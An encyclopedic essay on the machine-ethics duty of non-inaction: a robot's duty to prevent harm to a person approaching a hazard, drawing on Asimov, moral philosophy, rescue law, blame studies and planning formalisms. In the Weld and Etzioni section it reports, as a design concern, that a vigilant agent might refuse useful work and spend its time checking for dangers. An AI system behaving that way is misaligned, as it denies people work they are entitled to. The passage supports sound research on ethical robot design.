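# The duty of non-inaction: requiring a robot to minimise harm to a person approaching a hazard

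## What the duty says and where it comes from

The duty of non-inaction requires a robot or other autonomous machine to act when doing so would reduce harm to a person. It goes further than ordinary safety, which requires only that the machine itself not injure anyone. The duty belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that follow ethical rules when they choose what to do.

In the standard case, a robot is crossing a room on an errand while a woman walks towards a hole in the ground that she has not noticed. The robot's sensors detect both her and the hole. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, set out the case in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The robot has four possible next moves: stand still, turn left, carry straight on or move right. Carrying straight on takes it into the hole, and moving right probably ends in a collision with the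 woman. Standing still or turning left keeps the robot safe and avoids contact with her, but she falls in.

A robot that lets a person walk into a hole without touching her has obeyed a rule against injuring people. To do better, it must predict where she is going and how each of its possible moves would affect her. If it moves to the right, it might bump into her, but she stays out of the hole. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe that collision as "against the rules" but more ethical, because the fall would harm her more.

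### The principle, part by part

Under this duty, a robot that predicts a hazard will harm a person must take whichever available action leaves her least harmed. Formally, let $A$ be the set of available actions and $h(a)$ the harm the robot predicts for her if it takes action $a$. The robot must pick an $a$ in $A$ for which $h(a) \le h(b)$ for every $b$ in $A$.

The duty protects people, not the robot or its errand. But a robot can only protect those it recognises as people. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a study of Isaac Asimov's science-fiction stories about robots, pointed out that this depends heavily on how designers describe a human being. A description based on height, skin colour or accent would leave some people unprotected.

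A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a pit, a hot surface or a moving vehicle. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses the word more broadly, to include discriminatory bias. "Harm" can also be read broadly. Clarke mentions a mind-reading robot in Asimov's fiction that tells people what they want to hear because it takes the First Law to cover hurt feelings. The hole case avoids this difficulty because it involves only physical injury, which a robot may be able to predict.

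The duty of non-inaction requires prediction because the harm has not happened yet. A robot that need only avoid injuring people can largely do so by monitoring its own movements and whatever is close to them. A robot under this duty must also judge where the woman is heading and whether she will stop. If it judges wrongly, it either stands by while she falls or gets in her way when she was about to turn aside.

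An available action is anything the robot can do, given its body, its position, its knowledge and the time remaining. This includes carrying on with the errand and standing still, so the robot must judge doing nothing by its predicted harm, like any other action. The duty can require only available actions. In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), robots sit and watch as a weight falls towards a man, having learned that electric cables lie between them and him and that touching the cables would destroy them. One explains afterwards that it would have died on the way and the weight would have crushed him anyway. As far as the robots knew, no available action would have reduced the harm, so the duty did not require them to move.

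The last part, "least harmed", makes the requirement comparative, so the person need not come away unharmed. In Clarke's example, Robbie, the robot nursemaid in Asimov's first robot story, snatches up a little girl at full speed and knocks the breath out of her because a tractor is about to run her down. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot can continue its errand. Winfield's version of the rule begins by checking for this, and he calls the component that simulates the robot's possible actions and compares their outcomes a consequence engine.

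### The two clauses of Asimov's First Law

The best-known statement of the duty comes from fiction. In the short story *Runaround*, Asimov (1942) gave his robots three laws. The First Law begins, "A robot may not injure a human being", which is non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm by one's own actions. It continues, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm", which is the duty of non-inaction. The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders and the Third requires them to protect their own existence, each only so far as the laws above it permit.

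According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov introduced the First Law by itself in "Liar!" in May 1941. He credited the formulation of all three laws to his editor, John W. Campbell, and to a conversation they had in December 1940. Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's early stories.

The plot of *Runaround* depends on the second clause. A robot called Speedy is stuck circling a pool of selenium, because a casual order draws it towards the pool and an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation drives it back. The engineer Powell breaks the deadlock by walking out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes. An antique robot comes after him, although it was built never to move without a rider, and ignores his order to stop. Then Speedy recovers and carries him to the shade. Neither robot was about to injure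 Powell, so the clause against injury gave them no reason to move.

Asimov also wrote about robots without the inaction clause. In "Little Lost Robot", published in 1947 and collected in *I, Robot*, a research station orders robots whose First Law only forbids injuring humans, because earlier models kept pulling staff away from radiation that people could tolerate for a while. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that such a robot could hold a heavy weight above a man and let go, knowing that it could catch the weight in time. Letting go would not break the law, since the robot could still prevent any injury. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, because gravity would then cause the injury.

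The argument succeeds only if the robot judges letting go separately from what it does next. A robot that judged the whole sequence as one act would have to count the man's death as its own doing. But a controller that picks one movement at a time is ordinary engineering, and Calvin has found a real loophole for a robot built that way. In such a robot, deleting the inaction clause also weakens the prohibition on injury.

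The clause can also be defended outside fiction. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) argue that holding back does not avoid the moral problem, since a decision not to act has a moral dimension of its own. They are replying to writers who hold that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the right thing to do, and they point to the long argument over active and passive euthanasia. Their reply does not establish that letting harm happen is as bad as causing it, but the non-inaction principle needs only the weaker claim that standing by is a choice that can fairly be criticised.

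The duty is also narrower than general benevolence. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern* distinguishes non-maleficence (not causing unjustified harm) from beneficence (ensuring that the people affected by a system benefit from it). Non-inaction falls between the two. It requires the robot to keep the woman out of the hole, but not to carry her shopping.

### A test code, under several names

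Asimov's laws were never a serious proposal for governing machines. Clarke treats them as primarily a literary device, ambiguous enough to keep generating plots. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) goes further and argues that the stories show what is wrong with such a system. In its example, a car that followed the First Law literally could not brake hard even to avoid a collision, because hard braking would give its passengers whiplash. It also repeats an example from the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, of a surgical robot that could never make the first incision of a life-saving operation.

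Both examples count against a law that forbids all harm. They are much weaker objections to the comparative principle, under which the car brakes because whiplash is the lesser injury and the surgeon cuts for a similar reason. Other objections still apply to the comparative principle. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, observe that the laws give no way to choose between two people in danger when the robot can save only one. Erica Neely, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), accepts preventing harm as a reasonable goal for an ethical machine, but doubts that any machine could prevent every harm and holds that an ethical agent would also have other goals.

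Engineers use the laws all the same. Bremner and colleagues programmed them into a robot because they are well known and simple, but deny that they are a viable code of machine ethics. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes them as "a test code of ethics, despite their obvious shortcomings". The practice has spread to language models. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes the laws among its hand-written "constitutions", or sets of governing rules, in both the original version and a later one that adds a law protecting humanity as a whole. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) puts the longer version into a prompt for grading answers as ethical, neutral or non-ethical. A well-known test code makes errors easy to spot because people already know what results to expect.

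"Non-inaction" is an uncommon label. Writers on Asimov usually refer to the "through inaction" clause, and roboticists tend to speak of proactive ethical reasoning, which Bremner and colleagues contrast with reactive reasoning. Earlier designs gave the robot an ethical component that could only veto actions proposed by the rest of the controller. If the software running the errand never proposes stepping into the woman's path, the ethical component cannot add that action, and she will still fall. A robot under the duty of non-inaction therefore needs a way to generate possible rescues as well as judge them.

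### What kind of machine, and what kind of rule

Researchers who ask whether such a robot deserves to be called ethical mostly start from the philosopher James Moor's classification of agents into four kinds. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences; Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of an assembly-line robot that puts a worker out of a job. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, has safety designed into it but no explicit ethics in its software. An explicit ethical agent, as Moor explains in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, has general principles that it adjusts or interprets to fit different situations. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and can often justify them, and at present only human beings qualify.

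A robot that stops whenever its bumper touches something is at most an implicit agent. One that predicts the woman's fall, compares its options under a stated rule and then intercepts her is arguably an explicit agent, although Winfield, Michael and colleagues concede in *Machine Ethics* that the line between the two remains controversial. They also report the objection that such robots are merely "safety plus" machines. They answer with the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. This keeps the child safe, but it is also a moral act because of the intention behind it. A robot has no intentions of its own, but it embodies those of its designers.

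This answer proves too much, since a handrail also embodies its designer's good intentions. Winfield and colleagues take a more modest claim from a moral philosopher they quote, that the robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration". This claim is easier to defend, and it distinguishes the robot from a handrail, which cannot attend to any moral consideration.

The relevant consideration is the outcome for the woman, which places the robot nearer to consequentialism than to deontology, the two main families of ethical rule. Consequentialist rules judge an action by its results, and deontological rules judge it by whether it complies with a duty or a prohibition. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the difference with another woman, who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him on the subway. A consequentialist approves because she has increased the overall well-being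 of those involved, and a deontologist approves because people have a duty to help those in distress. Non-inaction has elements of both, because it is a duty but working out what it requires means comparing outcomes.

Builders have mostly approached the duty in terms of outcomes, for practical reasons. Winfield wrote in another Robohub article that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with deontological ethics. Bremner and colleagues explain that a deontological test depends on the purpose behind an action, and a robot's purposes are hard to attribute correctly.

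The choice of rule changes what the robot may do at the hole. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines three principles precisely enough to apply to this case. Its deontological principle permits any plan that contains no inherently bad action. If the designers have marked colliding with a person as bad, the robot may stand still but may not step into the woman's path. Its utilitarian principle (utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory) permits a plan only if the final state is at least as good as every other state the robot could have reached. This principle forbids standing still, because a bump is better than a fall. The non-inaction principle also forbids standing still, but it counts only the harm to her and not the benefit of finishing the errand.

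The remaining principle is do-no-harm, which amounts to non-maleficence on its own. Where $p_0, \ldots, p_m$ are the facts that hold once the plan is complete, the plan is permissible if and only if

$$\bigwedge_i \big(Bad(p_i) \rightarrow \neg Caused(p_i)\big)$$

The rule requires that the plan not cause any of the bad facts. The woman lying in the hole is a bad fact, but on the usual understanding of "cause", a robot that stood still did not cause it, so standing still passes. If the robot steps across and bumps her, it causes the bump, which is also a bad fact, so that plan fails even though its outcome is better. As *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) notes, a ban on inflicting harm also gives no clear guidance once harm is inevitable.

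The word "caused" is important here. Deciding what a robot caused requires comparing what happened with a baseline, the course of events against which an action is judged to have harmed or helped someone. Tolmeijer and colleagues list this among the practical problems of consequentialism, since some outcomes would have happened whatever the machine did.

Whether bumping the woman away from the hole harms her depends on the baseline. Compared with her condition a moment earlier, when she was walking unhurt, the bump harms her. Compared with what would have happened without the robot, the bump helps her, and standing still makes no difference to her. The non-inaction principle needs no such baseline, because it compares the available actions only with one another. If the baseline for non-maleficence were the best the robot could have done for her, standing still would count as harming her,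 and the two clauses of the First Law would become one. A designer who wants to keep causing harm distinct from failing to prevent it therefore has to choose a baseline that excludes the robot's help.

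## Deciding when a robot owes a person help

Taken literally, the non-inaction principle has no limits. A delivery robot that followed it would stop for every person with an untied shoelace, and on a busy street it might never finish a delivery. Before writing the rule, a designer has to decide which people and hazards it covers, how likely and how serious the harm must be, and what the robot may give up to prevent it.

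### The designer's choices

The easiest choice is probably whom to protect. The robot should protect anyone in danger, even if its owner wants it to look after only customers or patients, because falling into a hole hurts a person whoever pays for the robot. It is harder to decide whether help should depend on who caused the danger. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research on rescues at sea in which two drunk people had caused the emergency. Participants condemned a rescue robot that saved those two instead of a single innocent victim, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. Their answers are about whom to save first when the robot cannot save everyone, so they give no reason to leave a drunk man in the water when nobody else needs help.

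The duty also needs a limit on what counts as a hazard, because harm is not always physical. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, mentions a robot doll whose realistic crying makes a toddler cry. Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, apply the First Law to recommender algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, because such software can damage democracy. They find that the law can support conflicting choices, since a user may be harmed by search results that ignore her preferences and, in the long run, by results that never challenge them. A robot with a few seconds to act cannot settle questions like that. Restricting the duty to physical injury leaves out real harms, but it gives engineers a requirement they can test.

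A single threshold for likelihood works badly because it ignores how serious the harm would be. A robot that must act whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10 per cent will step in to prevent a bruise at 50 per cent but ignore a 5 per cent chance of a fatal fall. Multiplying likelihood by seriousness corrects this. If a death counts as 1,000 and a bruise as 1, the fall scores 50 and the bruise 0.5. But multiplication also treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a large chance of a mild harm whenever the products match. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) points out that most people do not reason this way. They are usually averse to risk, and often care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about gaining the best. A designer who shares this attitude would make the robot respond to fatal hazards at lower probabilities than multiplication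 suggests.

It also matters whose attitude to risk the robot adopts. Clatterbuck and her co-authors distinguish a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude is set or tightly limited by its developers. Copying the user makes sense when the user bears the result, as in their example of an assistant that gambles on getting a table at a popular restaurant. At the hole, the owner's robot would be risking injury to a stranger, so the limits should come from the developers or whoever regulates them.

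Helping can also use energy or delay a robot's other tasks. Scheutz imagines a robot that finds a severely wounded man. It might carry him to hospital if that takes little energy, but only call for help and wait if it takes a lot. Scheutz thinks the robot should carry him however much energy it takes, but leaves open how to combine moral considerations with practical ones. One solution is strict priority, which ranks concerns and uses a lower one only to choose between options that tie on every higher one. If harm to people ranks above energy and errands, the robot always carries the man. Without thresholds, though, it would also abandon an urgent delivery to spare someone a scratch. Strict priority therefore works only if the designer first excludes trivial and remote harms.

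Harm that helping one person would cause to others needs separate treatment. In another of Scheutz's examples, a military transport vehicle refuses to turn back for missing soldiers because it already has people on board who need medical attention. The vehicle is already carrying out a rescue, so ranking that task below the new emergency would favour the missing soldiers merely because their emergency came later.

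### Doing harm and allowing it

How much the robot should give up to help a person depends partly on whether allowing harm is less bad than doing it, which moral philosophers have long disputed. If the two are equally bad, the duty to rescue should be as strict as the duty not to injure.

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot argued that negative duties, which forbid injuring people, are generally stricter than positive duties to aid them. She thought this distinction explains many of our judgements better than the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good aim but not as the means to it. In one of her cases, a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose to live, rather than to one who needs all of it. In another, a hospital could save five patients by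 making a gas, but this would send lethal fumes into the room of a patient who cannot be moved. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though his death would be a side effect. Foot's explanation is that the doctor fails to aid one person in order to aid five, whereas the hospital would kill one.

Foot's later paper *Killing and Letting Die* (1984) includes a case that suits a wheeled robot. Rescuers are driving to save five people from the tide. They may drive on without helping one person in danger elsewhere, but they may not drive over a man trapped on the road ahead. All these cases set one person's claim against other people's. In the hole case, the robot owes the woman both a duty not to bump her and a duty to save her. Foot's ranking therefore has less force there, since a bump would not sacrifice one person to another.

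Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) focuses on the duty to aid. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer draws from this the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He denies that distance or the presence of other possible helpers weakens the duty. The argument requires only that the passer-by's reasons for staying dry are much too weak, so it holds even if letting the child drown is not as bad as drowning her. Critics object that following the principle would take over a person's life, since there is always another child whom a donation could save.

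In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan attacks the distinction between doing and allowing itself. He argues that its defenders need an account that sorts cases as common sense does and explains why the difference matters morally, and that the accounts on offer fail. Some cases are hard to sort. Suppose a robot has parked in front of the hole, so that nobody can fall in, and then drives away to continue its errand. If the woman falls, the robot's movement made the fall possible, yet the robot seems to have withdrawn protection rather than pushed her.

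Kagan also criticised a popular argument against the distinction between killing and letting die. The philosopher James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do so but finds the boy already drowning and watches. The two seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Kagan replied that a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. A robot designer likewise cannot assume that a distinction has the same weight for a machine as for a person.

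Fiona Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) gives the explanation Kagan demanded. She argues that people's bodies and belongings are genuinely their own only if morality protects them from two kinds of imposition. Constraints on doing harm forbid others to damage them, and permissions to allow harm mean that people need not put them at others' disposal whenever that would help. Woollard accepts that some duty to aid remains, particularly when helping requires little sacrifice. Her account also helps with the parked robot, because she holds that removing a barrier can count as allowing harm when the barrier belongs to the agent removing it.

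### A bystander with no life of its own

On Woollard's account, the prohibition on doing harm protects the possible victim, and the permission to allow harm protects the possible rescuer. The prohibition applies in full to a robot bystander, because a person is as vulnerable to harm from a robot as from a human. But the main reason for the permission to stand by no longer applies, because an ordinary robot has no life to risk and its errand is someone else's project.

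This justifies Asimov's pairing of the two clauses better than he did. Scheutz makes a related point about a self-driving car that must either hit a boy or swerve into an occupied parked car. A human driver would also consider the danger to himself, but the car need not consider its own destruction.

The owner can object that the robot belongs to her. Woollard's account covers belongings as well as bodies, so the objection has some weight. But losing the robot is more like ruining the rescuer's clothes in Singer's example than losing the rescuer's life, and an owner can insure a robot. She has a stronger objection if the robot passes the same unfenced hole every day, because she could end up paying for a public rescue service that nobody else supports. The sensible remedy is to make the robot report the hole so that someone fences it, rather than let the robot ignore the next person who walks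 towards the hole.

A robot's maker has a reason to prefer that it stand by. If the robot knocks a woman over while saving her, she can sue the maker, whereas she may have no one to sue if it keeps out of the way. Clatterbuck and her co-authors note that reckless systems can expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. Fear of a lawsuit explains why a company might leave out the rescue function, but it is not a moral reason to let her fall. Makers might instead need legal protection for reasonable rescues, like the protection many places already give human volunteers.

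Of the usual reasons for limiting a duty to help, the interests of people who rely on the robot's task apply best to robots. A patient waiting for a robot to deliver blood has her own claim to that delivery, whether or not the robot or its owner has a life to lead.

### What the law requires of human bystanders

English and American law impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a widow alleged that a strip-mine operator had talked her husband into jumping into a trench full of water and then let him drown. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the operator had no duty to pull the husband out, because the operator was not legally responsible for putting him in danger.

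Some people do have a legal duty to help others. Parents must protect their children, and employers and transport companies must help their workers and passengers. Someone who creates a danger may also have to deal with it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to the next room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. A few American states have gone further by statute. Vermont, for example, requires people to give reasonable help to anyone exposed to grave physical harm, or face a fine of up to $100.

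Lord Hoffmann defended the general rule that people have no duty to rescue others in *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a case about a dangerous road junction. He thought that requiring someone to rescue others invades his freedom more than requiring him to take care in what he does. He also argued that it seems arbitrary to hold one person liable when many could have helped, which he called the "why pick on me?" argument. A robot has no freedom for the law to protect, but its owner can still ask why she should pay when others could have helped. Her objection is weaker when her robot is the only one close enough to act.

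German and French law start from the opposite rule. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to a year in prison, not to give necessary help in an accident or emergency when a person could reasonably be expected to do so, in particular without substantial danger to themselves or breach of other important duties. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code sets a maximum of five years in prison and a €75,000 fine for deliberately failing to help a person in peril, either personally or by calling for assistance, when this would pose no risk to oneself or others. Both laws excuse people who would endanger themselves by helping, but a robot does not need that excuse. The German exception for other duties and the French exception for risk to others are much easier to apply to a machine.

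None of these duties can fall on the robot, which is not a legal person. Hedlund and Persson report that in 2016 the European Parliament considered recognising robots as "electronic persons", with Asimov's laws as guiding principles. The suggestion met strong criticism and disappeared from later work on ethical guidelines. Hedlund and Persson argue that responsibility requires control and awareness, which robots lack, and they rewrite the First Law, including its inaction clause, as a responsibility of AI developers. Developers cannot predict everything a learning system will do, but Hedlund and Persson draw on other philosophers' view that developers can still be responsible for it, much as a parent is when supervising a small child.

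Existing law would probably divide the responsibility among several people. An owner asleep across town commits no offence under the German or French rule, because she does not know about the emergency. But a prosecutor could argue that a remote operator watching the woman through the robot's camera had both the knowledge and the means to help. An employer already has a duty to protect its workers, and a warehouse robot may become one way of doing so.

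Whether the maker is liable depends mainly on product liability law. The European Union's revised directive of 2024, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026, treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A woman injured in a fall near a delivery robot would have to show that people are entitled to expect such a robot to rescue them, and that its failure to do so caused her injury. She would have a better case if the robot had been advertised as a guard for building sites.

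### Whether people blame a robot for standing by

Psychologists have measured what people expect, though mostly in harsher cases than the hole. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the story, either a repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine sees a train with no brakes carrying four miners towards a wall. Throwing a switch would save the four but send the train into one miner on a side track. Participants judged the choice and rated how much blame the repairman or robot deserved for acting or failing to act.

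In the second experiment, 49 per cent of participants said it was morally wrong for the repairman to throw the switch, killing one miner, and 15 per cent said it was wrong for him to do nothing, letting four die. The order reversed for the robot, with 13 per cent saying it was wrong to throw the switch and 30 per cent saying it was wrong to do nothing. Participants also gave the robot more than twice as much blame as the man for doing nothing, but they still blamed it more for killing one miner than for letting four die.

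The result depends on the details of the scenario. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle changed the scenario so that hitting the lone miner would slow the train, which made his death the means of saving the others instead of a side effect. The difference between human and robot disappeared among the 199 participants, who blamed action more than inaction whether a human or a robot made the decision. The new wording also put more stress on the lives saved, so the change in structure may not fully explain the result.

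*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) is the largest replication among these studies and compared Japan with the United States. The first experiment used answers from 503 people in Japan who read the switch story. The second, run in both countries, used a new story in which opening a chute would stop the train but drop a worker to his death. In both experiments, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, and blamed the two about equally for acting.

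| Study | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, switch | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

*Average blame, from none to the most possible, on a slider (0 to 100).*

Inactive robots do receive extra blame, but the effect is modest. In the chute experiment its standardised size was 0.36, conventionally small to medium, and the difference was not significant in the American sample alone. Komatsu and colleagues also excluded participants who refused to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgement, removing 25.1 per cent of Americans and 18.7 per cent of Japanese in the robot condition. The averages therefore describe only people who were already willing to blame a machine. *Moral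 Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that an earlier Japanese study by Komatsu found no difference between robots and humans, although differences in method make that study hard to compare with the American work.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that this difference was the same for humans and machines. In their third study, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less. If that holds for rescues, a robot that stands by could reduce the blame on a human who also stands by.

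The mine experiments are only indirect evidence about the robot at the hole, because every rescue in them kills somebody, whereas this robot need only bump the person it saves. Many people would presumably expect a human at the hole to help too, and whether they would expect more from a robot is unknown. The experiments do give designers reason to doubt that people will excuse a robot for standing by because it is only a machine.

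### The First Law as planning constraints

Long before these experiments, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn the First Law into something a program could follow. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they asked how to formalise harm, how an agent can avoid causing it without excessive computation, how to resolve conflicts between avoiding harm and the agent's goals, and when an agent should prevent a human from harming herself. They worked on planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

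Their answer to the question about harm was a pair of constraints. The stricter one, `dont-disturb`, protects a condition $C$ throughout the plan. Let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the $j$th of $n$ actions, and let $\theta$ fill in the particular things that $C$ is about. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta$$

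This constraint keeps the agent safe by requiring that whatever satisfied $C$ at the start still satisfies it after every step. The weaker constraint, `restore`, makes the agent tidy up after itself. It requires only that $C\theta$ hold again at the end of the plan, and it does not apply if the goal requires $C\theta$ to be false.

To avoid harm, the planner checks each new action's effects against every `dont-disturb` constraint before adding it. Suppose a user asks a software agent to free disk space, and a constraint forbids deleting any file that has no backup on tape. If the agent considers deleting such a file, the check finds a threat. The planner can then respond in four ways:

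- **Disavow** the threat, if the supposed harm was already present at the start.
- **Confront** it, if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false.
- **Evade** it by making another part of the constraint true, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- **Refuse** the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Each check is quick, with time growing at most in proportion to the number of literals (elementary statements or their negations) in the action's effects multiplied by the number in the constraint, when the constraint is written in a standard logical form. Finding a safe plan can still take much longer, because refusing actions may force the planner to search further. In a conflict, `dont-disturb` always overrides the user's goal, and the goal always overrides `restore`.

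Weld and Etzioni thus gave working answers to their questions about harm, computation and conflict, but only under narrow assumptions. They assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its starting situation, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. The last assumption rules out the hole case, because the woman's walking is a change the robot did not make. The constraints also use the starting situation as their baseline, so if she is already in the hole when the robot arrives, `dont-disturb` gives it no reason to help her out.

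Vigilance, a proposal that was only sketched, would have an agent prevent a human from harming herself. It adds an argument to the constraint that names whose actions the constraint covers. With `self`, the agent guards against its own actions; with `Sam`, it tries to stop Sam from violating the constraint; and with `everyone`, it watches over everybody. Its proposers gave three reasons to doubt the idea. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away something a person is still using. Users would probably find it extremely annoying. And an agent without complete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for preventable dangers.

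The worry about endless checking is the most useful one for a robot builder, because the builder can address it by limiting the duty to dangers that the robot's sensors detect during its work. The robot would not have to search for others.

### A sample scope statement

A designer could combine these choices in a statement like this one:

The robot must take the available action that leaves a person least harmed when (1) its sensors, working normally, have detected her and a hazard that could physically injure her; (2) it predicts at least a 1 in 100 chance of death or permanent injury, or at least a 1 in 10 chance of an injury that needs medical treatment; (3) at least one available action would reduce the predicted harm; and (4) helping would not endanger anyone else, including anyone who depends on the robot's current task. The duty applies whoever she is and even if she is at fault. Delay,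 energy use and damage to the robot do not count against helping. If the robot created the hazard, the thresholds in condition 2 are a tenth as high. If only condition 4 is not met, the robot must raise the alarm and continue its task.

The figures are illustrative, and a builder would need injury data from the place where the robot will work. Separate rules have to cover a person who knowingly accepts the danger and any harm the robot causes while rescuing someone.

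| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A woman walks towards an uncovered hole near a robot on an errand | Yes | The errand can wait |
| Stopping her would wreck the robot | Yes | Damage to the robot does not count |
| A drunk man staggers towards a canal | Yes | Fault does not count |
| A loose shoelace carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken wrist | No | The chance is too low |
| The robot left a hatch open, with a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal fall | Yes | The robot created the hazard |
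| A child plays near a well that the robot's sensors cannot reach | No | The robot has no duty to search |
| A weight is falling on a man too far away to reach or warn | No | No available action would help |
| The robot is carrying blood to a patient who will die if it stops | No, but it must raise the alarm | Helping would endanger someone else |

The robot carrying blood is likely to attract the most criticism, because witnesses would see it drive past someone in danger. It must still raise the alarm, so the exclusion does not permit it to do nothing. French law also counts calling for assistance as a way of helping, and a shout from a loudspeaker may be enough to stop a woman who has not seen the hole.

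## Predicting that a person is heading for harm

The sample scope statement gives a robot a duty to act once it predicts, for example, a 1 in 100 chance of death. To make that prediction, the robot has to locate the person and the hazard, project her movement, estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, and judge whether she has noticed the danger. It then has to compare the risk with a threshold and respond, and she keeps walking during all of these steps.

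### From sensing to alarm

The robot first has to place the woman and the hole on the same map, and the hole may be harder to see. If a depth camera sits 1 m above the floor and the near edge of a hole 1 m wide is 5 m away, the camera can see only the top 20 cm of the far wall. From there a shallow trench looks the same as a lift shaft, so the robot cannot tell whether a fall would bruise her or kill her. The site operator can give the robot a map of known hazards and their depths, but the map will not show a newly opened manhole.

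Next comes her movement. The simplest method assumes that she will keep her present speed and direction. If she is at position $\mathbf{x}_0$ and has velocity $\mathbf{v}$, then after $t$ seconds she will be at

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \mathbf{x}_0 + \mathbf{v}t$$

A robot can predict a person's path by assuming that she will keep walking in a straight line at her current speed. If this line crosses a hole, the distance to the edge divided by her speed gives the time left before she reaches it. The assumption is reasonable for a second or two on an open floor, but it fails when people turn corners or stop to answer the phone.

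A robot can predict harm further ahead if it infers where a person is going. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, imagine a woman running down a corridor with a package, perhaps to deliver it to room 221, where opening the door is dangerous. If the robot only extended her current path in a straight line, it would predict that she would continue down the corridor without reaching the door. A robot that infers her destination could stop her before she reaches for the handle. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that a general model of human behaviour is "a daunting challenge", and suggest building models for particular settings, such as a factory hall.

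The chance of harm is the chance that she reaches the edge multiplied by the chance that she then fails to stop. The second number depends mostly on whether she has noticed the hole. Someone who has seen it will usually slow down or change course, and someone looking at a phone probably has not seen it. These signs are unreliable; for example, a blind pedestrian may never face the hole but still find its edge with her cane.

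The best evidence also tends to come late. Suppose that nine in ten people who walk towards the hole have seen it and intend to go round. At 6 m, 80 per cent of those who have seen it are still walking straight, and so is everyone who has not. A woman walking straight at that distance therefore has about a 12 per cent chance of not having seen the hole. At 3 m, only 20 per cent of those who have seen it are still walking straight, so if she has not turned by then, the chance that she has not seen it rises to 36 per cent.

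### The simulation inside the Bristol robots

Winfield's group in Bristol gave the robot a simulation of itself, the person and the room so that it could predict harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, took the idea from the theory that people think by mentally rehearsing actions and their likely effects, using the same mental processes as when they act.

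In their design, an ethical layer, separate from the software that runs the errand, checks the robot's actions before they are carried out. The errand software proposes several possible actions. For each one, a simulation runs forward from the present state of the room, using models of the robot's controller, the person and the surroundings. It passes the predicted outcomes to another component for scoring, and the cycle repeats as new proposals arrive. Because every simulation includes the person's movement, the robot can predict that she will reach the danger if it continues its errand but not if it gets in her way.

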